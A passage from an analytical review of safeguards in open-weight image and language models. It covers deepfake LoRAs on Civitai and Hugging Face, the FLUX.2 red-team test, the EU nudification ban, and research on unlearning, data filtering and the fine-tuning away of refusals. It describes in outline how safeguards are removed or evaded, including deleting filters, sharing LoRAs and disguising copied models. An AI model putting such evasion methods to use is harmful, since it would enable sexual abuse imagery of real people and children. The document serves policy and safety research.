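The LoRA figures, from Hawkins and colleagues, are for teaching a model one person's likeness. The fine-tuning figures, from Creţu and colleagues, are for teaching filtered models to depict children in ordinary pictures. Restoring sexual content to a strictly filtered model might take more images or more time. The last row uses figures from the Stable Diffusion 2.0 model card. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, training that model would cost $400,000.

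By Creţu and colleagues' standard, an open-weight model is secure if adapting it is nearly as laborious as training a new one. No safeguard in common use meets that standard. Training a new model takes about 800,000 times as long as making a LoRA to adapt an existing one.

The table leaves out the work of finding images, installing software and learning to use it. For a newcomer, this work probably takes much longer than the 15 minutes of training, and a shared LoRA removes only part of it.

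### One file, many users

Hawkins and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much sharing reduces the training time per download. By the end of 2024, people had downloaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai 14.9 million times, an average of about 433 times each. At 15 minutes of training per model, that comes to about two seconds per download.

A small group supplied most of the files. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had posted 975 models, while 1,397 had posted only one. An obstacle that stopped everyone who posted only one model would have removed half the uploaders but only 4 per cent of the models. Deterring casual makers therefore does little to reduce the supply as long as the committed ones carry on.

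Demand also favours reusable tools. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined Civitai's bounties, which are rewards users offer for work they want done, and found that most were for a LoRA. The person who posted the bounty, and anyone else who obtains the file, can use it to make any number of pictures.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined variants of two model families. Among those based on Stable Diffusion, 7.3 per cent depicted an identifiable person, compared with 29 per cent of those based on Flux, which came out in August 2024. Among the models of identifiable people, 96 per cent depicted women, and these received 98 per cent of the downloads on Civitai.

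These figures count tools and don't measure how much abuse people commit with them. A single download might produce no sexual pictures or thousands of them, and Hawkins and colleagues generated none themselves. They relied on uploaders' tags and could see only public files. A LoRA of someone's face also doesn't restore nudity to a model that can't produce it. Most of the files are therefore evidence of how easily people add a likeness, which a filter on sexual images was never meant to prevent.

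In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people in 41 days of posts from a 4chan board early in 2026. A commercial detector attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 per cent to Flux, and 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These shares are estimates, because the detector picks the most likely source for each item. They also exclude photographs in which only the clothing had been altered, because the detector often mistakes those for real ones.

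About 56 per cent of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Nobody is likely to have published a LoRA of a private person, but current tools can work from one photograph, so people only need to share a model that can produce sexual content in general. Of the 1,451 sexual models that board members linked to, 864 depicted particular people, and the other 587 covered scenes or types of person. A model of a scene or type works for any victim, and someone has to make it only once for each base model.

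### What child protection analysts see

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) draws on the work of analysts who are legally permitted to search for child sexual abuse material. It concludes that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who generate such material, because the models run offline and no one moderates the prompts. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 models for download, including LoRAs that reproduce known victims' likenesses. An offender described in the foundation's earlier work had shared models of 128 victims.

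Some of these forums ban members who try to use hosted services such as Grok, for fear that the police could trace them. If one open model became harder to misuse, these offenders would probably look for another open model before turning to a hosted one.

The foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Offenders, forums and image models existed before that rise, so better video technology is the most likely cause. This is evidence that new models can add to harm even when older ones are freely available. However, the foundation does not report which models made the videos, so its figures can't be used to determine what restricting any one model would have prevented.

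The analysts also can't see files that offenders keep offline or send through encrypted networks, and they record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. They base their conclusion about open models on what offenders discuss and share, not on a count of images by model. Forums of this kind attract committed offenders, who are the least likely to give up when a tool becomes harder to use.

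Misuse is also getting easier. The foundation reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness of a child from one reference image, without a LoRA.

### Who would give up

Ó Ciardha and colleagues base their case for friction partly on Seto's Motivation-Facilitation Model, a theory of sexual offending. It separates a person's motive from the conditions that make acting on it easier, such as a lack of supervision. A private, easy-to-use tool is another such condition. If the theory is right, some people with a motive will not act on it when the tool is harder to use.

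Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, provide some evidence that skill still matters. They analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan thread between June and November 2025. In 17,702 of them, someone asked for an image, and only 62 of those requests received one or a resource for making one. Many people evidently wanted these pictures but did not make them, even though the thread was full of LoRAs, which are useful only to people who can run them.

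The true number of answers is probably higher, because Medeiros and colleagues used a text-reading program that often missed the action a post described, and they could match a request only with a direct reply. Some people whose requests go unanswered also learn to make images themselves. Of 172 named users who posted generated images, 71 had started out in another role, and 40 of those had first been in contact with someone who taught others. Named users wrote fewer than 5 per cent of the comments, so they may not be typical.

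Others turn to "nudify" apps, commercial services that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude one. These apps are a serious problem for the argument from friction. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles should be especially effective because many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that nudify apps are often involved when children make such images of their peers. A teenager who uses one doesn't have to modify the model. If the app runs on an open model, its operator has to undo the restriction only once for all its customers, and an hour of fine-tuning is a trivial expense for a business. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image. A trained-in restriction would protect the teenager's classmates only if it made the app noticeably worse or more expensive, or noticeably delayed its release.

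Kamachee and colleagues also compare open models to digital piracy. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find copies. This is good evidence that small obstacles change behaviour, but the comparison with image models is weaker. A person who gives up on a pirated film can buy the same film, while someone who wants sexual pictures of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Search engines also control how most people reach pirated films, whereas one developer's restriction does not affect other models.

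The remaining arguments concern norms and law. The first widely used tools shape what a community expects and builds, so an unrestricted release can create a group devoted to misuse. A safeguard also allows legislators to penalise those who deliberately break it. Both effects are plausible but harder to measure than downloads.

### Moving to the least restricted model

The strongest reply to Kamachee and colleagues is that users will simply move to whichever model is least restricted. They call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and reject it. A simple model of the choice shows when it holds. Suppose a person values the images that model i can make at v_i, and the effort of getting them costs c_i. The person picks the model with the largest difference,

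$$\max_i\,(v_i - c_i)$$

and does nothing if every difference is below zero.

Suppose an old unrestricted model is worth 5 to an abuser and takes 1 unit of effort to use, for a net benefit of 4. A new model worth 9 that takes the same effort has a net benefit of 8, so the abuser switches to it. If a restriction raises the effort of using the new model to 6, its net benefit falls to 3 and the abuser stays with the old one. The restriction has kept the abuser from making more convincing images, though it hasn't stopped the abuse. Someone who values the old model's crude pictures at less than 1 and the new model's at less than 6 would give up altogether.

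Restricting a new model does not reduce harm if an older, unrestricted model is just as good. The benefit also disappears once somebody publishes a LoRA that removes the restriction, because misusing the model then takes little more effort than if it had never been restricted. A restriction therefore helps most when the model is clearly better than its unrestricted rivals, and only until somebody shares a way around it.

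When Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, people who made sexual images mostly used the versions before and after it. The Stable Diffusion family was still the largest source of synthetic images in Cui and colleagues' sample more than three years after its first release, so many abusers are content with models that nobody can withdraw. But a better model attracted new activity even though the old ones were still available. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, which also suggests that a community can adapt a model it likes within weeks.

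Misuse of video models is highly concentrated in a few models. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for the names of ten popular open-weight video models. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 86 per cent of the results on three forums for sexual content, compared with 40 per cent on three ordinary forums. If a few models account for most misuse, their developers' decisions could affect how much of it occurs, unless users would be nearly as satisfied with the next best model.

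Wan is an awkward case for supporters of restrictions. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate images out of the model's training data, but Cui and colleagues point out that users can still fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the filter was not a strong safeguard, but Alibaba published no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or whether users undid a strong one.

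### What would decide the question

The two sides make different predictions about total abuse across all models. Suppose a developer releases a model that is clearly better than its rivals, with a restriction that lasts. If users simply switch to other models, about as many people will make abusive images as would after a comparable unrestricted release. If the added friction deters people, fewer will make them, and the drop will be mostly among beginners and occasional users. Both sides expect the restricted model's share of abuse to fall, so a fall would not show which side is right.

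To test this, researchers would have to sample abuse images regularly before and after several releases, as Cui and colleagues did once, and estimate which model made each image and how many people were making them. They would also need to include nudify apps, because people who stop making images at home might use those apps instead.

Medeiros and colleagues came close to such a test. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and mentions of LoRAs and other resources rose briefly on 4chan in July and August. The researchers suggest that users may have moved there. But their data begin on 9 June, so they can't compare the rise with the level before the ban. They also measured mentions of tools, which may not match the number of images people made.

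The best test of whether a restriction reduces harm would involve an ability that no unrestricted model yet offers, because users would have no equally good model to switch to. Realistic video was such an ability until recently, but Wan's filter either was too weak or did not last, so Wan's release could not provide evidence of what an effective restriction would have prevented.

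## Who keeps restrictions in place after an open image model is released?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide which restrictions stay in force. People who build websites and apps on the model choose whether to add a filter, and model-sharing sites choose which files to accept. Governments can place legal duties on suppliers, as the European Union did in 2026. These measures affect people who use open models through a website or an app, but have little effect on a copy saved on a home computer.

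### Four layers of safeguards in FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company combined several kinds of safeguard in FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight image models. First, it removed nude and pornographic images from the training data, along with known abuse images, which it identified with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation. It did this partly because a model might combine lawful material into an unlawful picture.

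Second, the company fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts in both image editing and generation from written prompts. Editing needs its own safeguards because a user can upload a photograph of a private person and ask the model to undress them, without first training a LoRA.

The third layer applies when someone builds a service on the model. Black Forest Labs supplies filters, and the licence for its most capable open models requires anyone running those models to use filters. Finally, the company watches for misuse after release, asks websites to take down offending material, and may ban people who break its rules.

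The filter requirement applies only to the family's larger models, one with 32 billion parameters and two with 9 billion, which have a non-commercial licence. The two smallest, with 4 billion, have the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. This matters mainly for businesses, which can build a paid app on one of the smallest models and leave out the filter without breaching the licence.

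Black Forest Labs may have judged that these models needed the requirement least. The small models produced the fewest violations in its tests. The company also expects these to be the models people most often run on their own computers, where only the first two layers have any effect.

### What the FLUX.2 test measured

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. In some it asked for forbidden pictures directly, while in others it scrambled the words, hid the request in an innocent scene or tried to assemble the picture from harmless parts. In the editing tests, Cinder asked the models to undress people, make them look younger or merge several people into one sexual image.

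Human labellers judged the results. For intimate images, they considered whether the person was undressed and whether anyone could still identify them from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. This measures the harm more closely than the nudity detectors used in most erasure studies, which can't distinguish a real person from an invented one.

The five FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The suppression training accounted for much of the difference, cutting violations by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. Those earlier versions had presumably already been trained on filtered data, so filtering alone left the models able to produce a good deal of violating content, as it did in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments.

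It is harder to tell how often FLUX.2 still fails, because Black Forest Labs published each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Suppose a rival model complied with half of prohibited requests and FLUX.2 with one in twenty, and each attempt were independent. A user would need 5 attempts with the rival for at least a 95 per cent chance of success, and 59 with FLUX.2. At five seconds a picture, the 59 attempts would take about five minutes. The company reports that ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining violations, but this helps only where an operator runs the filter.

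The most important gap is that the test "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or adding a LoRA. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing an attacker needs to modify the model. That is plausible, but many erased concepts have returned in other models after brief fine-tuning. Academic groups have tested for this with a few hundred training steps, so cost is unlikely to have prevented a similar test of FLUX.2, at least for nudity. Without that test, the results apply only to FLUX.2 as released.

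The company also commissioned the test, chose the rivals and published the results. Still, it compared several models under the same attacks and stated the main limitation.

### What FLUX 3 discloses

Black Forest Labs has published much less about the safeguards in FLUX 3, which reached the EU market on 16 July 2026. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data on a standard form. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts the data at more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, and describes both as "safety-filtered".

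On illegal content, the form mentions preprocessing, removing duplicates and filtering, and refers readers to a company policy. It doesn't give the filter's cut-off, the number of images removed or any test results. By comparison, Stability AI's 2022 model card for Stable Diffusion 2.0 named the detector and gave its cut-off.

Companies only have to give a general description on the form and can keep their methods secret, so the omissions don't show that the filtering was weak or that nobody tested the model. But they leave a reader unable to judge either point from the summary. The summary also doesn't help readers compare FLUX 3 with FLUX.2 or find out whether the company will release the new model's weights.

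### Most tools on Hugging Face have no filter

A licence that requires filters depends on the people who build tools to add them. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined how many builders do so on Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2.9 million models and about 1.5 million Spaces. Spaces are small web programs that let people try a model in a browser, free and without installing anything. Visitors can't edit a Space's code, so even Stable Diffusion's old safety checker would restrict them.

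For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. According to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the review covered nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 had a filter. Most of those used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, nearly four years after its release.

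The code review can't detect every safeguard. A Space may pass the prompt to another company's service that has its own filter, or use a model with restrictions in its weights. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore also tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain request to make that person topless. Seven complied. The test was small, but it shows that those seven had no effective restriction against even the simplest form of misuse.

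### What people asked for

To find out how people use such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. Every visitor got an error message instead of an image. The researchers stored only what people submitted, not their accounts or addresses.

They collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages and used a language model to sort them, checking a sample by hand. The model classed about 790 of them (73 per cent) as sexual. Of these, 83 per cent were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7 per cent) concerned a minor.

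Only 3.6 per cent of requests involved a recognisable individual, such as a celebrity. This is much lower than expected, given the thousands of celebrity LoRAs on Civitai. The difference is probably because an editing model doesn't need a LoRA of the person.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high, since someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and removing exact duplicates would leave each new version in the count. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they couldn't tell visitors apart. They also don't know how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real. Sexual requests were common on these Spaces, but the figures don't measure what share of Hugging Face's users make them.

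### Could the host add the filter?

Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content made without consent. Two days after the audit appeared, Senator Margaret Hassan questioned the company in a letter from the Joint Economic Committee. According to the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools adopt, and had said it wasn't technically able to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that the company could "easily filter" what goes in and out.

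Hugging Face's objection has some merit. Each Space is a separately written program, so a single filter would have to find the prompts and pictures in more than a million programs that may handle them differently. But the company doesn't need to scan everything. It could start with the tools that have the most likes, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did. It could require a filter in popular editing tools, test each tool with a few forbidden requests, and suspend any that carry them out.

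In a 5 August update, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project's web page, describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could, which it takes as proof that automatic detection is feasible. A Space's author could still try to make the tool detect the test and block such images only then, or republish the tool under another name. Authors who merely forgot to add a filter have no reason to do either, and there may be many of them, since most of the tools that failed the audit were presented as ordinary image editors.

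### Civitai's ban and the copies

A host can also refuse models that depict real people. Civitai did this in May 2025, after pressure from its payment processors. In *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision and said it would remove all 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had studied. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models in all.

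Many of the deleted models reappeared elsewhere. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the deletions, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes software they wrote to copy models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. Using Wagner and Cetinic's list, the reporter found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the total.

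The uploaders disguised the copied models with names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face wouldn't find them. They also built a separate website that indexes the copies. A visitor enters a model's old name, old address or file hash, and gets sample pictures and a link to the copy.

Hugging Face could also use the hash to find the copies. It could compare its files with the list of deleted models and remove exact matches, much as LAION removed links to known abuse images. But changing a single byte of a file produces a different hash, so the uploaders could defeat the comparison with a simple script. Hugging Face would then have to examine the pictures a model makes, which is slower.

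The ban made these models harder to find but did not eliminate them. Anyone could previously search for a famous name on a popular website, but after the ban a person had to know about the archive or the Discord group, or ask someone who did. The ban's effect therefore depends on how many people bother to look.

Civitai's rule is relatively easy to apply, because a moderator only has to recognise that a model depicts a real person. Hugging Face had no such rule when 404 Media examined its policy, which covered sexual content and harassment. A LoRA of someone's face isn't sexual in itself, so under that policy a moderator had to judge what people would do with it. But Civitai's simpler rule also removes lawful models. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people may want to mock.

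Reports from outsiders prompt some removals. When the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of teenage celebrities, the company deleted only some of them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Pages promoting nudify services also disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though WIRED couldn't establish that its questions were the reason. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found that the company had removed one language model for cyberattacks and left many others (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Black Forest Labs' plan to ask websites to remove abusive versions of its models depends on how thoroughly hosts respond.

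### The European ban

Until recently, developers and hosts mostly decided for themselves which safeguards to provide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this by adding two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

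Parliament and the member governments adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the member governments first added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included a similar one. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

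A supplier breaks the ban in either of two cases. The first is supplying a system whose purpose is to make such material, which describes a nudify app. The second concerns systems with other purposes, such as a general image model. Here the supplier is at fault only if both of the following are true:

- The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that people can obtain without significant technical modification.
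- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The ban on intimate images is much narrower than a ban on nudity. It excludes cartoons, unidentifiable people, and pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so sexual images of invented adults remain lawful under it. Images of real people who have consented also remain lawful under it, and the regulation expects suppliers of systems for making such images to provide a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Image classifiers cannot detect whether someone has consented.

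The European Union's regulation allows evaluators to use a system to check whether it complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material, but only where national law gives them a suitable defence. Researchers in those countries could eventually gather direct evidence instead of relying on substitutes such as images of children wearing glasses.

### Would a removable filter be enough?

The regulation's introductory text lists measures that suppliers could use, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the forbidden material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. A website that runs a good filter on its own servers could therefore rely on that filter to comply. It is doubtful that the original Stable Diffusion checker would be adequate even on a website's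 own servers, because it has known gaps.

A company that released a capable downloadable model today with only a removable checker, however, would probably break the ban if the model could readily make sexual images of identifiable people. Suppliers have to take account of foreseeable ways round a safeguard that don't require "significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code is hard to describe as significant, and it is foreseeable because people have been doing it for four years.

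Trained-in restrictions have a better chance of passing because removing them takes further training, but the regulation doesn't define a significant modification. Making a LoRA can take only minutes, and adding one that someone else made takes less time. A trained-in restriction may pass if the test is how much work the first person had to do to remove it. But if the test is how much work an ordinary user has to do, the restriction could become inadequate once someone shares a LoRA that removes it.

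The regulation makes some allowance for open releases in its rules on correcting misuse. Corrective measures must be reasonable given how the supplier distributed the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example. A developer could, for instance, publish a better version or ask hosts to delete files that remove the safeguards. The allowance applies only after misuse comes to light, so the developer still needs adequate safeguards at release.

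The regulation requires safeguards that demonstrably work, so a supplier would need evidence like the test Black Forest Labs commissioned. That test left out fine-tuning and LoRAs, which raises a legal question as well as a technical one. If adding a LoRA isn't a significant modification, the company has tested only part of what it must prevent.

A developer might also argue that it published a model, not a system. Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On that view, the duty would fall on whoever builds a usable tool from the weights. The argument would be weaker for a release like Stable Diffusion's, which came with a script for making pictures. The regulation also refers to open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers meant the ban to apply to at least some of them.

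The Commission may settle some of these points in its guidelines on the ban, though courts will ultimately decide what the law means. The draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

### Hosts and private users

The ban applies to people who put a system on the market, put it into service or use it. Someone who publishes an undressing tool as a Hugging Face Space could fall under it. It is less clear whether the ban covers Hugging Face, which supplies the computers and the web address. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, presents this as the ban's weak point, because the ban targets apps while the tools that do the undressing are further up the supply chain.

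Regulators have other ways to put pressure on hosts. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the day the ban took effect that the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudify apps reach people through their platforms. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the French government's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the Hugging Face audit to the Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content.

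The ban on use has a larger gap. It applies to deployers, which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so it probably doesn't cover someone who turns a colleague's photograph into a fake nude at home. A 2024 EU directive partly fills this gap by obliging member states to criminalise creating such an image and then making it available to the public, as Bouchaud and Semenzin explain. Someone who creates one and shows nobody may fall outside both laws, unless national law goes further.

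In February 2025, the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed making it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover a LoRA trained for that purpose even if it never left its owner's computer, but probably not a general image model. It would therefore apply to home users, whom the EU ban does not cover, though police would still have to find the file. WIRED reported in July 2026 that Britain also planned to ban nudify apps by the end of the year.

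In the EU, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban was then only one day old, so this is better evidence of how many services regulators have to deal with than of whether they will succeed.

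## Do open language models show the same pattern?

Open language models show much of the same pattern. Users can delete a filter that runs beside the model, and further training quickly undoes most changes that developers make to finished weights. Filtering the training data looks more promising for text than for images, because in some experiments models had difficulty learning a technical subject that the filter had removed. Tests from 2026 suggest that filtering works mainly when the missing text is hard to get.

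The main worry with open language models is that they could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Researchers avoid training models on the most dangerous material, so they use stand-ins such as medicine or programming, much as Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses.

### Filters, refusals and unlearning

A developer can publish a classifier alongside a language model to check prompts and answers. Casper and colleagues think such filters are worth releasing but call them trivial to disable. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was also trivial to disable.

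Most developers also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, but it affects how the model responds more than what it has learned. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, so a user may remove them by accident.

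The counterpart of concept erasure in language models is unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a particular subject while keeping the rest. Developers of unlearning methods often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted beyond several hundred steps when outsiders tested it.

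Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that removes one ability, survives tampering and spares related skills, but found none. In one test, two models refused all 159 questions about geography. When the researchers offered possible answers and asked about each one, the models picked the right answer 91 per cent of the time, provided it was on the list. Choosing the most common suggestion on each list would have worked about as well, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Their programming test is more convincing. In each of five runs, they removed much of a model's ability to write Perl without much harm to its Python or Bash, and training on eight examples then restored at least half of what the model had lost.

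Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a release is safe enough.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the data before training instead. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

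The stronger filter used a list of technical terms and discarded every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the suspect documents in the final stage to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

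The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped any question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well on general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters removed so much text that there may be side effects these benchmarks miss.

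They then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could resist. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. By contrast, Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image model produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on safe ones.

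The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, much as an image editing model can work from an uploaded photograph. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. But no defence they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information. The researchers also note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help to use it.

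O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The text they used for the attack came from a larger collection of datasets and tests, not all about biology, that cost more than $200,000 to make. They infer that gathering good data for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

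### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured what a capable attacker could then do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing and expert staff, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

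They trained the refusals away almost completely without harming the model's general ability. They also trained one copy, with access to a web browser, to do as well as possible at biology, and another to do as well as possible at computer security.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The security scores barely changed. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

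According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability, the company's term for a model that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

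That decision rested on a comparison with the models of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that each release in a series could look acceptable beside the last while the series as a whole greatly increased risk. OpenAI also tested its own product, but it did measure the model after hostile modification, which Black Forest Labs did not do for FLUX.2. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

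The study provides less evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues cite this as a failure of filtering, but halving a dataset is very different from removing it. When Friedrich and colleagues removed half of the unsafe images from their data, they also got well under half of the benefit of removing them all. Wallace and colleagues did not test the effect of training gpt-oss on the missing documents.

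The size of the largest open language models gives them some protection against tampering that Stable Diffusion lacked. Stable Diffusion could run on a gaming computer, but these models need a lot of expensive hardware to run, and even more to fine-tune. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore expects mainly well-resourced groups to tamper with them, though any such group could publish its modified copy for others to use. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally Z.AI released the weights. Stable Diffusion also had a staged release, but its weights leaked during the stage meant for researchers.

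### Filtering by the word

Later experiments confirm that filtering works better than unlearning, but their results differ on how long the effect lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by removing either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents left it at the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models and did little damage outside medicine.

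Undoing the word-level filter also took about 13 times as much further training as undoing a common unlearning method. The filtered model still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so at twice the rate of the unfiltered one, so a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject without learning the subject itself.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering alone much less effective. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with about a billion parameters. The model then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding occasional training steps that pushed the model away from medical text while it was still learning everything else raised the amount needed to 2.1 million tokens, with little loss of general ability.

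The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* is partly due to differences in how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi's model was also much smaller. Their result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but it means that claims about how long a filter lasts need to specify what counts as recovery.

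### Are facts harder to put back than pictures?

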